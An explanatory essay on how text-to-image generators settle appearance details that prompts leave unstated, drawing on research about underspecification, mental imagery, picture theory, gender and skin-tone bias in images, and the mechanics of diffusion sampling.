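# How image generators settle what a prompt leaves unsaid about people's appearance

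## Prompts that leave a person's appearance open

A text-to-image system is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini offer one, and so do many design tools. The picture always contains far more visible detail than the prompt. Somebody who asks for a man on a beach gets a particular sky, surf and man, with a face, a build and a pair of shorts that the user never mentioned. A short story about the same man need never mention his skin tone, but a picture normally has to show one, so the system has to supply it. It is harder to say whether the system can infer the skin tone from what the user wanted, and two short prompts show most of the difficulty.

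The prompt "a person walking a dog" specifies a person, a dog and a walk. It leaves out the person's skin tone, gender, age, build, hair and dress, along with the dog's breed, the street, the weather and the country. An *unstated attribute* is a visible property of a depicted person that the prompt does not mention. This is an *underspecified prompt* because many visibly different pictures would satisfy it equally well. A picture *commits* on an attribute when it shows a particular value for it. For example, a picture of a grey-haired woman in a raincoat commits on age, gender and dress.

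The second prompt is "delegates signing the US Constitution in 1787". It too doesn't mention skin tone, gender, age or dress, or even the number of delegates, but it names a real event. Thirty-nine delegates signed in Philadelphia that September (one of them through a colleague), all of them white men, in the coats and knee breeches of the period. The youngest was 26, and Benjamin Franklin, the oldest, was 81. If a user wants the people as they were, the prompt is an *accuracy-seeking request*, and history supplies most of the missing details. Another user may deliberately want the delegates to look different from how they did, which makes it a *reimagining request*. Lin-Manuel Miranda's musical *Hamilton*, with its mostly non-white cast of founders, made such recasting familiar to a large audience, but users of Google's Gemini complained in 2024 about racially varied founders they had not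 asked for.

Most current systems make the picture in one of two ways. A diffusion model starts from random noise, and a neural network guided by the prompt removes a little of the noise at each of many steps until a picture remains. An autoregressive model produces a sequence of image tokens, which are numerical codes for small pieces of a picture. It picks each token based on the prompt and the tokens before it, and a decoder then turns the sequence into pixels. Both processes involve chance, because the diffusion model's starting noise is random and the autoregressive model draws each token at random from the likely options. Running the dog prompt again therefore usually produces a different person and a different dog. Both processes generate the person's appearance along with the rest of the picture, so neither needs a separate step for specifying age or skin tone.

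### Ambiguity and missing detail

*Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022), a position paper from Google Research, distinguishes two easily confused ways a prompt can leave a picture undetermined. One is ambiguity, where the words have a few distinct readings. In "the man picked up the bat", the bat is either an animal or a piece of sports equipment. When a cat chases a mouse on a skateboard, either animal might be riding, or both. Three people "holding a large book" may share one book or each hold their own.

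Other descriptions have a single clear reading but leave out details. A monkey cutting a cake must be using some tool, even if the description doesn't mention a knife. A woman eating breakfast with her pet must be in some country, and what counts as breakfast or a pet depends on which one. Hutchinson and colleagues sometimes use "underspecification" to cover both ambiguity and missing detail, as researchers on language processing often do. For questions of appearance, the useful sense is the narrow one, missing detail.

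A prompt can be unambiguous and still leave a person's appearance open. "A person walking a dog in a red coat" is ambiguous because the coat may be on the person or on the dog. Without "in a red coat", the sentence has only one meaning, but it still doesn't specify what the person looks like. An ambiguous prompt has a short list of readings, and the user can perhaps settle it with one extra word. The dog walker's possible appearances are too many to list, because skin tone and age vary continuously, dress varies without end, and the attributes multiply. Even a crude grid of six skin tones, three gender presentations, four age bands and ten outfits gives 720 combinations.

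A user can leave less open by writing more, but only up to a point. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that any description of reasonable length has to leave out a great deal of visual information, and that the words a user does add often allow a range of appearances. What counts as "tall" or "dark-skinned" depends on the point of reference, and they contrast Japan with South Africa. English also makes some details easy to omit. Its grammar doesn't require a writer to give a person's gender, so "a boss addressing workers" is a complete description that leaves out the boss's gender. A Spanish speaker would normally have to choose between *jefe* and *jefa*.

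Even when a prompt leaves out a detail, users won't accept every way of filling it in. One of the paper's examples is clothing. By ordinary social convention, a picture should show people dressed even if the prompt never mentions clothes. A naked dog walker would match a prompt for a dog walker, but almost none of the people who typed that prompt would accept the picture. These unstated limits come from shared assumptions about what doesn't need to be said.

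The 1787 prompt does not fit neatly into either category. It is underspecified because it omits the delegates' looks. Like the sentence about the bat, it also has a few separate readings, but they differ in the purpose of the request, not in the meaning of a word. "Delegates" means the same thing to a user who wants history and to one who wants the delegates recast. Hutchinson and colleagues define a scene as a small fragment of a real or imagined world, and they warn that an underspecified prompt may have one interpretation that agrees with reality and others that do not. That warning applies fully to the signing but barely to the dog walker, since there is no actual walk to get wrong. Hutchinson and colleagues add that people may not expect truthfulness from an entertainment application. The same prompt may therefore call for different pictures in a game and in a classroom tool.

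### What a user's silence can mean

*Intent inference* is the work of figuring out, from a prompt and its context, what the user wants but has not said. On appearance it starts from silence, and silence is compatible with at least five states of mind:

1. The user has a definite picture in mind and has not described it. Whoever types "a person walking a dog" may be thinking of her grandfather and his terrier, and may not notice that the words leave him out.
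2. The user wants accuracy and takes it for granted that a picture of a real event will show the people who were there.
3. The user wants a reimagining and thinks that this is obvious from the setting, or has mentioned it somewhere other than in the prompt.
4. The user wants a range of people, either to choose among them or because a set of pictures in which everybody looks alike would be wrong for the purpose.
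5. The user has no view. The dog matters, or the autumn leaves do, and any plausible person may hold the leash.

Five people could write the 1787 prompt in exactly the same words and each want something different. A designer may be remembering Howard Chandler Christy's painting of the signing, which hangs in the US Capitol, and want those poses whether or not the room ever looked like that. A history teacher wants the men who signed. A theatre company needs a poster for a production with a cast of Black women. An illustrator wants to see several possible casts before choosing one. A lawyer making a slide on contract drafting wants a quill, some parchment and a few people bent over a table, and hasn't thought about their faces.

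The wording doesn't distinguish these users, but what they leave out makes some readings more likely than others. A user who wants the founders recast knows that this departs from what most people expect, and so has more reason to mention it than a user who wants them as they were. Without other context, a bare prompt with a date in it is therefore more likely to be a request for history. This inference is modest. It fails for the theatre company if the cast came up earlier in the conversation, and it doesn't help with the dog walker, because people don't expect a particular skin tone or age there in the way they expect white men for 1787.

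The five meanings also apply more to single attributes than to whole prompts. The lawyer may care about eighteenth-century dress but not about age. The woman with the grandfather in mind cares about his age and his cap, but may not be able to say what colour his trousers were.

Let *V* be the set of values that an attribute can take and *A* the subset that a given user would accept. For a user with a definite picture in mind, *A* has one or very few members. For a user who wants historical accuracy, *A* contains the values that history supports, so it has one value for the delegates' gender but ranges from 26 to 81 for their ages. A request to reimagine the scene replaces at least some of those values with others. For a user with no view, *A* is nearly all of *V*, excluding only absurd values. The wish for a range of dog walkers does not fit this scheme, because it is a condition on several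 pictures taken together.

### How much people picture

In five studies with more than 1,800 participants, Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman (2023, *Non-commitment in mental imagery*) found that most people leave basic features of an imagined scene unsettled, including features that would be obvious in a real image. Many people may therefore write prompts without a finished picture in mind.

Study 1 asked participants to imagine, as vividly as they could, a person who walks into a room and knocks a ball off a table. The researchers then asked whether their mental image had included each of nine properties, among them the colour and size of the ball, the shape of the table, and the person's height and hair colour. Scientific American's *Images in the Mind's Eye Are Quick Sketches That Lack Simple, Real-World Details* reports that 78 percent had left out at least two of the nine. Most participants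 had pictured the size of the ball, but the person's height and hair colour were often missing.

Study 2 used four other scenes. Ullman's (2023) blog post about the work, *The Mind's Lazy Eye*, reports that nearly everyone had settled where the person stood in relation to an animal, or how big a piece of fruit was, but very few had settled the person's clothes, age, perceived gender or build. These are largely the attributes that a picture of a dog walker has to show.

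In Study 3, people could also answer "I don't know", "I don't remember" or "Other", in case they had been using "not part of my image" to report a blur or a lapse of memory. Only about 4 percent of responses used these options. Weak imagination doesn't seem to explain the gaps either. Studies 4a and 4b found a very weak link between the number of properties people pictured and how vivid their imagery was, and Ullman notes that even people who reported very high vividness left out basic properties.

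Study 5 matters most for recovering a user's intention. The researchers removed the "not part of my image" option and asked people to describe each property in their own words. In the earlier studies, about 80 percent had said the person's clothes were not part of their image. In Study 5, 99 percent described the clothes, some in details as specific as ripped light jeans and a red streak on the sole of a white shoe. Ullman thinks people invented these details when asked, without noticing that they were doing so. He concedes that the data are also consistent with people having had the full outfit in mind all along and reporting it accurately.

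A related rival explanation is that people form rich mental images but fail to notice or store parts of them, just as they overlook parts of a real room. In 2023, Ullman proposed testing this by showing people real pictures for a moment and checking whether the details they miss are the ones that others leave out of imagined scenes. A later preprint, *Non-commitment in mental imagery is distinct from perceptual inattention*, reports this comparison among three experiments with 3,895 participants in total. It found no correlation between the two kinds of omission. The experiments also found that people imagine a scene's main entities and their positions first, then physical properties, and finally surface details such as colour and texture.

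A small study by researchers outside the original team found similarly sparse mental images. In *Blind spots in the mind's eye*, Arslan and Kominsky gave 38 people a short riddle about a truck driver who easily avoids a cow on an unlit road, and had them imagine it for at least a minute. On average, they pictured 4.87 of nine features, or 54 percent. Nobody pictured all nine, and fewer people pictured the driver's clothes than any other feature.

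These findings are least secure as a guide to prompts when it comes to gender. Discover's *Why Your Imagination May Be Leaving Out Crucial Details* reports that a strong majority did picture the person's gender in the scene with the ball, so the low figure Ullman gives for the scenes of Study 2 is not a general rule. The same article points out that clothes will be more prominent when the person is a bride or a clown, and this may well be true of a delegate of 1787 too, since period dress is central to the scene. Skin tone is not among the properties these accounts name. It may often stay blank, as hair colour did, since surface details such as colour tend to come last, but that is an extrapolation, and a strong majority did picture the colour of the ball. All the evidence is self-reported. The participants were also told to imagine a scene, whereas someone commissioning a picture may have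 spent longer imagining it, or may have a use in mind that fixes some of the details.

Even with those discounts, not every user seems to have a finished picture in mind. Many people who type "a person walking a dog" probably intend no particular skin tone or coat, so the system has no such intention to infer. There is still a set of acceptable results, the *A* of the earlier notation, and the sensible aim is to produce a picture within it. Any picture will specify more attributes than the user did, but this is a mistake only if one of those choices falls outside the set.

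An attribute can still have a right answer even if nobody pictured it. In Harvard Gazette's *Imagination* (2026), Ullman gives the example of an imagined strawberry. People asked what colour it was will say red, perhaps without having pictured any red, because they know what colour strawberries are. He compares this to holding 17 times 63 in mind without working it out. The comparison fits the strawberry better than the ball on the table, because the product is 1,071 whether or not anyone calculates it, but the ball has no colour until somebody makes one up.

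The two running prompts differ in whether facts settle what the user left out. A teacher who types the 1787 prompt may picture a table, a document and some vague figures without faces. She would still object to a delegate who looked nothing like the men who signed, because she knows roughly who they were and was relying on that. She would therefore accept only a narrow range of images, even though she pictured no faces. As with the ball, no fact settles what the dog walker looks like, so a user with no view would accept a wide range.

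In a middle case, no fact settles the person's appearance and the user has no picture in mind, but the user still has a habitual assumption. *Investigation of gender bias in the mental imagery of faces* (Kunst and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that people more often think of the typical human being as male than female, a bias that researchers have seen mainly in tasks that use language. A user who never pictured the dog walker's gender might therefore be slightly surprised by a woman but not by a man. Most such users would presumably keep the picture anyway, but a system that learned to minimise surprise would end up reproducing the habit as if it were what the user wanted.

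Asking users afterwards what they had meant will not reliably separate these cases. Study 5 suggests that nearly everyone will give a detailed answer without feeling that they are making it up. Someone who complains that the coat in a finished picture is wrong may be comparing it with a coat they imagined a second ago. Once formed, that preference is real and worth acting on, but it is poor evidence that the system misread an intention when it made the picture.

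## How far pictures and text can avoid describing appearance

Philosophers argued about incomplete mental images long before Bigelow and colleagues counted what was missing from them. They wanted to know whether the mind works with something like pictures, and part of the argument depended on whether a picture can leave a property unspecified. If it can't, an image generator has to settle the dog walker's skin tone, while a writer can always leave it out. Both the claim about pictures and the claim about text need qualifying.

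### What a picture can leave open

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* describes two examples that Daniel Dennett used in 1969. In the first, people who are asked to imagine a tiger can't say how many stripes it has. Dennett thought that a picture of a tiger always has a definite number of stripes, so what these people have in their heads is not a picture. In the second, people imagine a tall woman wearing a hat. They can usually say what kind of hat it was, but often not whether she wore a watch. A painter has to decide whether she wears a watch unless something hides her wrists, but a writer can describe her without mentioning watches at all.

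Ned Block named the two ways of leaving the matter open. A picture is *explicitly non-committal* about the watch when something in it, such as a long sleeve, hides the wrist. A description is *inexplicitly non-committal* when it doesn't mention whether there is a watch. Dennett's claim was that pictures can be non-committal only in the explicit way. Block, Jerry Fodor and Michael Tye replied that this may be true of photographs but not of pictures in general, and they called the mistake the photographic fallacy. In a stick figure of a woman, nothing hides her wrists, but the drawing has too little detail to show whether she is wearing a watch, and nobody who looks at it concludes that she isn't.

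This reply works better for the watch than for the stripes. A child who draws a tiger in a few lines and adds stripes still draws some number of them. Fodor answered that there may be no fact about how many stripes an out-of-focus photograph contains. Ullman recounts another reply, from Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues, that people can also be unsure how many stripes a real tiger has. Similarly, a photograph of a woman shows a definite hairline and definite wrinkles, but a viewer may be unable to tell whether she is 35 or 45.

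Different kinds of picture therefore have to settle different things about their subjects. In *Understanding Pictures*, Lopes (1996) makes this variety the central fact that a theory of pictures has to explain. Australian "x-ray" pictures, cubist collages and pictures in two-point perspective each draw attention to different features of their subjects. An x-ray painting of a fish shows its backbone but needn't show the colour of its scales. The claim that "an image must commit" is too broad to cover all of these, but it is much more plausible for sharp colour photographs of people, which many users of image generators want.

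Roman Ingarden, a Polish philosopher, described the gaps in text in *The Literary Work of Art* (1931). If a story opens with an old man sitting at a table and never mentions what the table is made of, then on Ingarden's view the table is neither wooden nor iron, because nothing settles the matter. He called such gaps, which real tables don't have, *places of indeterminacy*. Every story has many of them, and readers fill some in as they read, often without noticing. An illustrator or casting director has to fill in many more. Casting a play, for example, always settles a character's skin tone, because the audience sees the actor. When the producers of *Harry Potter and the Cursed Child* cast Noma Dumezweni, a Black actor, as Hermione in 2015, some readers objected, and J.K. Rowling answered that she had never specified white skin.

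Ullman suggests, though he says this goes beyond his data, that imagination works much as an engineer would build a video-game scene. To show a person knocking a ball off a table, she would first create objects with sizes and positions, leave their other properties unset, and render an image only if she needed one. On this account, a scene can stay open until someone renders it, and users of an image generator are asking for the rendered version.

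### Hiding a person's appearance on purpose

An artist can leave a person's looks open in several ways. In a 2014 post on the philosophy blog Aesthetics for Birds, John Kulvicki treats some of them as ways of disregarding part of a picture. Blurring a photograph discards its fine spatial detail, so it shows less about the shapes of things. Cropping it leaves a picture of a smaller part of the scene.

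It follows that different methods hide different attributes. Applied to the dog walker, they come out roughly like this:

| Method | Gender | Skin tone | Age | Dress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View from behind | Hair, build and clothes still give cues | Visible on neck and hands unless covered | Posture and hair give cues | Visible |
| Silhouette | Outline gives cues | Hidden | Posture gives cues | Outline only |
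| Heavy blur | Partly hidden | Partly visible | Mostly hidden | Colours visible |
| Stick figure | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden, apart from a child's size | Hidden |
| Crop to the hand and leash | Partly hidden | Visible | Partly hidden | A sleeve at most |

Blurring hides skin tone least well because broad patches of colour survive it. A view from behind hides the face but still shows the whole coat. Only a stick figure hides nearly everything, and it does so by leaving out almost all the detail people want from a picture.

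Artists sometimes hide a face because they don't know what it looked like. When Howard Chandler Christy painted the signing of the Constitution, he worked from portraits of the delegates, but he found none of Jacob Broom of Delaware, so he obscured Broom's face. This works for one man in a crowd, but a painting of all thirty-nine delegates with their backs turned would be a strange record of the event, and their coats would still show that the scene was set in the eighteenth century.

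Hutchinson and colleagues propose making this kind of withholding a policy, which they call *Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out*. Under this policy, the picture is a model of what the user meant, so it should leave open as much as the prompt does. Let *W(T)* be the set of scenes that fit a text *T*, and *W(I)* the set that fit an image *I*. Other things being equal, the ideal image has *W(I)* = *W(T)*, meaning that exactly the same scenes fit the image and the prompt. Scenes with walkers of every age and skin tone fit "A person walking a dog". Only a tiny fraction of those scenes fit a sharp photograph of a grey-haired woman in a raincoat, but most of them fit a stick figure with a dog.

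Hutchinson and colleagues suggest blurring elements outside the foreground, drawing stick figures, and turning people away from the viewer. Whatever the prompt specifies should still be clear. If a user asks for eight tall buildings, she should be able to count eight in the picture.

These methods have serious drawbacks for a user who asked for a photograph. A stick figure isn't a photograph. Blurring the background doesn't hide the dog walker, who is in the foreground, and blurring only the walker makes it look as if an editor has concealed the person's identity. Showing the walker from behind is more natural, and many good photographs do this. But it fails for a portrait, where people expect to see the face even though, as Hutchinson and colleagues note, descriptions rarely say so. They also point out that viewpoint has its own connotations, and that a low camera can make a person look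 powerful or vulnerable. To hide details the user didn't mention, the system therefore has to choose a viewpoint, which the user didn't mention either. The formula leaves out this added choice, because viewpoint is a property of the picture and not of the scene.

The policy suits some requests well. The lawyer who wanted a slide about contract drafting could use a close-up of a quill, a sheet of parchment and a hand, though the image would still show a skin tone and probably a cuff. Hutchinson and colleagues themselves expect that returning a varied set of images, an approach they call *Ambiguity In, Diversity Out*, will be more practical for most uses.

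### How often image generators hid these attributes

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *A Friendly Face*, counted how often three image generators left a person's gender, skin colour or age unreadable. In October 2022 they asked DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for a "portrait of a person", with and without adjectives such as "powerful" or "friendly", and collected 408 images from each generator. They labelled every image themselves, marking gender as male, female, gender neutral or no gender information available; skin colour as darker, lighter, in-between or absent; and age as older, younger, in-between or absent.

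The scheme distinguishes an androgynous person from a person whose gender doesn't show. A picture of an androgynous dog walker shows gender presentation just as much as a picture of a bearded one does, while a distant silhouette may not show it at all. A study that counted androgynous people and such silhouettes together would overstate how often pictures leave gender unspecified.

Few images left a person's gender, skin colour or age unclear. For gender, at least one of three annotators chose "no information" on 6 percent of Midjourney's images, 6 percent of Stable Diffusion's and none of DALL-E 2's. For skin colour, the shares were 6, 1 and 3 percent in the same order, and for age they were 8, 11 and 4 percent. These shares lean high because a single annotator's choice was enough for an image to count. The images counted mostly showed people facing away, faces behind an object, blurred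 features, or skin in colours such as purple.

Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that their design made such images unlikely. They asked for a "portrait", which implies a face. They also added the name of a colour film, Kodak Portra 400, to the Midjourney and Stable Diffusion prompts to get photographic results, and when DALL-E 2 produced a drawing or a black-and-white picture, they ran it again. So the low figures apply to photographic portraits from systems that are now four years old. The appearance of someone shown at a distance, such as a dog walker across a park, might be much harder to judge.

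The annotators also disagreed about what the readable images showed. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Across the three systems, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 for gender, from 0.54 to 0.76 for age, and only from 0.54 to 0.64 for skin colour. Skin colour was harder to judge partly because the lighting varied between images. Even though every pixel in a colour photograph has a specific shade, people can still disagree about whether the person in it has light or dark skin.

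### Whether a neutral figure looks neutral

Everyday emoji use tests, on a large scale, whether a picture can leave skin tone open. Since 2015, the Unicode standard has let people give many emoji one of five skin tones, and an emoji without a chosen tone usually appears in a cartoon yellow meant to be neutral. In *Black or White but Never Neutral* (2021), Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater showed 488 participants social media posts with controlled text and emoji and asked about the identity of each post's author. Both Black and White participants associated the yellow emoji with a White author, and the association was stronger among White participants.

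The participants were judging who had written a post, which is not quite the same as judging whom the yellow hand or face depicts, but the result still suggests a problem for the formula in Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out. The formula counts the scenes that an image *could* show. A yellow face is consistent with any skin tone, but viewers may still assume one. Stick figures have a similar problem with gender. The plain figure means a person on a pedestrian crossing but men on a toilet door, where designers add a skirt to indicate women. If an image generator drew the dog walker as a plain pictogram, the image could satisfy the formula while many viewers saw a man.

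Readers can also fill in details that a text omits, so leaving out a doctor's gender doesn't guarantee that readers won't assume one. But the gender is still unstated, so a reader who assumed a man can accept a later "she" without disbelieving anything in the earlier sentence.

### Where language forces a choice

A writer's freedom to leave things out depends on the language. Roman Jakobson argued in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959) that languages differ mainly in what they oblige a speaker to convey, since any of them can express nearly anything. His example was the English sentence "I hired a worker". A Russian translator has to choose between a male worker, *rabotnika*, and a female one, *rabotnitsu*, and decide whether the hiring was completed, though the English sentence specifies neither. The Russian sentence, in turn, doesn't specify whether it was "a" worker or "the"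 worker.

Grammatical gender doesn't always reveal a person's gender. In Spanish, the dog prompt becomes *una persona paseando un perro*, and *persona* is grammatically feminine whatever the person's gender. The delegates become *los delegados*, a masculine plural that traditionally covers mixed groups as well as groups of men, so it rules out little more than a group made up entirely of women.

Gender is harder to leave out of a longer text. An English writer can type "a person walking a dog" without a pronoun, but a story about that person will soon need "he", "she" or "they". Singular "they" keeps the gender open, though some readers will now take it to mean that the person is non-binary. Avoiding the choice altogether takes skill. Anne Garréta wrote a French novel, *Sphinx* (1986), without revealing the gender of the narrator or the narrator's lover, which meant avoiding adjectives and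 past participles that would have shown it.

Names can reveal more than pronouns do. "Maria" suggests a woman, and many names also suggest an ethnic background. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Those with White-sounding names such as Emily Walsh drew about 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha Washington, although none mentioned race. So a storyteller who names the dog walker has probably narrowed what readers will picture.

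Translation software, like an image generator, sometimes has to specify what its input leaves open. Turkish uses one pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it", so *o bir doktor* doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but an English translation normally does. Google Translate used to return a single version, typically "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. In December 2018, Google began showing feminine and masculine translations side by side for such sentences. Two versions cover the choice between "he" and "she" fairly well, but two pictures couldn't cover the many ways a face can vary.

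### Images and text compared at scale

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of how images and text handle an unstated attribute, in this case gender. The researchers took 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", from a database of English words. In August 2020 they collected the top 100 Google Images results for each category. Three paid coders judged the gender of each face, and their judgments gave each category a score from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men).

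For text, the researchers used word embeddings built from more than 100 billion words of Google News. Word embeddings represent each word as a point in space, with words that tend to occur together placed close to each other. A category scored as more male the closer it was to words such as "he" and "man" compared with "she" and "woman".

The two scores correlated at 0.5 across the 2,986 categories that had both. The images were more extreme than the text, both for categories associated with women and for those associated with men. They also leaned further towards men overall, averaging 0.14 against 0.03 for the text. For 685 occupations, the researchers compared both scores with official US figures for 2019. The actual workforce averaged 0.08, the text 0 and the images 0.15, so the images exaggerated the male majority by about as much as the text understated it.

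None of this directly measures how often text leaves gender out. An embedding can place "surgeon" near "he" even if most sentences about surgeons don't mention gender. The text scores also had to be rescaled for comparison with the image scores, although the main findings held under other rescaling methods.

In an experiment from the same study, Guilbeault and colleagues recruited 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished. Apart from a control group, which searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars, each participant looked up 22 occupations and uploaded either a written description of each from Google News or a picture of each from Google Images. Annotators labelled a text as gendered if it used male or female pronouns or names for the person, and an image as neutral if it showed no face or only an undecipherable one. On a scale from 0 (no gender association) to 1 (complete association),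 the images scored 0.42 higher than the texts on average.

A gap of that size can arise even if writers are no less biased than photographers. Suppose a share *c* of the descriptions of an occupation specify gender, and *s* is the male share minus the female share among those that do. If neutral descriptions score zero, the average score is *c* × *s*. If 80 percent of the gendered descriptions are male in both pictures and texts, *s* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for both. If every picture shows a gender but only a third of the texts mention one, the pictures score 0.6 and the texts score 0.2. The whole difference comes from how often each medium specifies gender.

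The uploads also affected what people believed. Participants who had searched for images reported gender associations 0.06 stronger than those who had searched for text, while the text group didn't differ from the control group. For the occupation "model", the average rating was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group, so even the text group was far from neutral. Gender-neutral descriptions may avoid reinforcing an assumption, but these results give little evidence that they remove it. Pictures had a stronger effect even when both media indicated gender, with an average association of 0.41 after a gendered image and 0.35 after a gendered text. A test of implicit bias gave weaker evidence, as the image group scored higher than the control group but its difference from the text group was not statistically significant.

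Reese (2024), in *Online Images Speak Louder Than Words When It Comes to Gender Stereotypes*, quotes Guilbeault as saying that images of occupations "force the communicator to convey gender". This is about right for what people usually get when they search for a picture of a doctor, but "force" is slightly too strong, since his annotators needed a neutral label for pictures without a readable face.

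### Unrequested attributes as hallucinations

If pictures of people nearly always settle details that the user left out, evaluators need to know when that is a fault. Most tests of image generators check whether the picture contains what the prompt asked for. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in a short position paper called *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, argue that evaluators should also examine what the generator added, and they call these additions hallucinations. The generator might add an object, such as oranges in a picture of "a bowl of apples", or a relation, as when "a man and a dog" consistently produces a man walking a dog on a leash. Their example of an *attribute hallucination* is the prompt "a doctor", which may consistently produce a man in a white coat.

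Under their formal definition, if a prompt *P* contains an object with no explicit attributes, any attribute in the image that *P* doesn't imply is an attribute hallucination. Taken literally, this covers almost every photorealistic person. A picture of the dog walker would contain hallucinations of gender, skin tone, age and dress, as well as the dog's breed. A woman doctor in a green sweater would count as a hallucination just as much as the man in the white coat. Silhouettes and stick figures would score best, so a benchmark built on this definition would reward developers for withholding detail that most users want.

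Kasaei and Rohban's own examples describe something narrower, a pattern across many images. They write that a prompt "may consistently produce" a certain figure or "may always yield" a certain cake. But their formal definition applies to one picture at a time, and one picture of a male doctor can't show such a pattern. A better definition would depend on whether one value turns up more often than it should across a large set of outputs. That requires specifying how often it should turn up, which Kasaei and Rohban don't do.

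What counts as a hallucination also depends on how "implied" is read. The 1787 prompt doesn't logically entail knee breeches or white men, so on a strict reading even a perfectly accurate picture of the signing would be full of hallucinations. If "implied" includes what any informed person knows about the event, the accurate picture has few hallucinations, and a delegate in jeans would count as one. But a user who wanted the founders reimagined could then get a picture with no hallucinations and still be unhappy with it.

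The term "hallucination" also invites an unhelpful comparison with text. Kasaei and Rohban define it broadly, as content that comes from a model's prior knowledge or biases and not from the input. Readers mostly know the word from chatbots that invent court cases or citations, which do harm when somebody believes them. An invented dog walker doesn't mislead anyone in this way, and the picture is at fault only if an added attribute falls outside the user's set *A*. Kasaei and Rohban are right that a test which checks only the requested elements would miss such an attribute.

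### Gender, skin tone, age and dress

The contrast between images and text is weakest for gender, because some languages make it hard to leave out. A Turkish writer can omit a person's gender for pages, while a Russian writer may reveal it with the first past-tense verb. English falls in between. Photographs readily show perceived gender, and Fraser and colleagues' annotators agreed on it more than on any other attribute. A photographer who wants to hide it has to deal with hair, build and clothing as well as the face.

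Text and pictures differ most clearly on skin tone. English, Spanish, Russian and Turkish grammar doesn't require writers to state it, although names and settings may suggest it. Any skin visible in a colour photograph has some tone, and blurring the picture or showing the person from behind doesn't reliably hide it. The lighting may leave viewers unsure how dark the person's skin is, but they can usually rule out some tones.

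Pictures and text are both vaguer about age. English writers often indicate a rough age when they choose "girl" over "woman", and everyday Mandarin and Japanese have separate words for an older and a younger brother. A photograph narrows age to a range rather than an exact number. These ranges can still be biased. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* describes an analysis of 1.4 million online images that suggests women appear younger than men across occupations and social roles.

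Clothing is the easiest attribute to leave out of a sentence, but one of the hardest to avoid in a full-length picture. A writer can mention a dog walker without describing their clothes, while an illustrator has to choose between, say, a raincoat and a tracksuit. Even a silhouette of the delegates signing the Constitution needs breeches and long coats for viewers to recognise the scene as 1787.

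## How an image model settles what the prompt omits

When a diffusion model generates an image of the dog walker, the person's clothes, age and gender take shape together out of random noise. No single step determines whether the walker wears a raincoat or a tracksuit, whereas an illustrator chooses one at some point. Researchers have only recently begun to trace where and when each of these features becomes fixed.

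### From noise to a person

When Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022, is given the prompt "a photo of a person", a text encoder turns the words into lists of numbers. The program then fills a grid with random numbers. This grid represents the picture in compressed form, and a decoder will turn it into pixels at the end. If decoded now, it would show only static. With many sampling methods, this starting grid is the only source of randomness, so the same grid and prompt give the same person every time.

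A denoising network then works on the grid in repeated steps. If *z*₀ is the clean grid and *ε* is the noise, the noisy grid at step *t* is

*z*ₜ = *α*ₜ*z*₀ + *σ*ₜ*ε*

where *α*ₜ and *σ*ₜ set the mix. The network estimates *ε*, and rearranging the equation turns that into an estimate of the finished picture. In the early steps this estimate is a blur. The developers trained the network to minimise squared error, and the answer that does so is an average over all the pictures that could lie under the noise. An average of young and old faces, bearded and smooth ones, has no definite age or gender. Each step removes some of the noise, which leaves fewer pictures compatible with the grid, and the average sharpens into one person.

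Each patch of the picture draws on the words of the prompt in the network's cross-attention layers, and on the other patches in its self-attention layers. The prompt "a photo of a person" specifies no gender, age or clothing, so cross-attention cannot supply them. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that the choice must start in the random noise. The noise may happen to favour long hair in one patch and lipstick in another, and the paper hypothesises that self-attention spreads such cues until the patches form one consistent person.

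The training data and the prompt set the odds that a picture shows a man or a woman, and the noise determines the outcome for each picture. The noise would explain why one picture shows a woman and the next a man, but not why a model would draw men nine times out of ten.

### Why the odds are uneven

During training, developers add noise to a captioned picture, have the model predict that noise, and adjust the model to reduce its error. The error doesn't measure who ought to appear in the picture. The model reduces it best by learning which visual details tend to accompany a caption. If most pictures captioned "engineer" show men in glasses, the model's engineers will mostly be men in glasses. A model's *default* for a trait is the value it produces most often when nothing in the prompt or its context calls for that value.

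Captions can make a default stronger than the pictures alone would, because people seldom mention what they regard as ordinary. Suppose that half the people in a training set are women, and that captioners write "person" for 30 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women, using "man" or "woman" for the rest. The share of men among the pictures captioned "person" is then

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.75

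So a balanced collection produces a three-to-one lean. The same arithmetic applies if captioners write "Black woman" but leave out "white", write "elderly man" but leave out "middle-aged", or mention a wedding dress but not jeans.

Those figures are invented, and the evidence for the pattern is indirect. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, cites Wolfe and Caliskan, who found that CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, applies the bare label "person" more readily to white and male faces. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder, so the association could carry over, but Wolfe and Caliskan did not count what the captions left out.

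A technique called classifier-free guidance probably widens the lean. At each step, the program runs the network once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

guided estimate = (1 + *w*) × (estimate with prompt) − *w* × (estimate without)

In an idealised version, this takes the probability that a picture would have the caption and raises it to the power 1 + *w*. In the invented example, captioners were three times as likely to write "person" for a man as for a woman. With *w* = 1, the ratio becomes 3² = 9, and the share of men rises from 75 to 90 percent. Real samplers follow this rule only roughly, so it can't predict an actual share, but it shows how a moderate imbalance in the captions could become a nearly uniform default.

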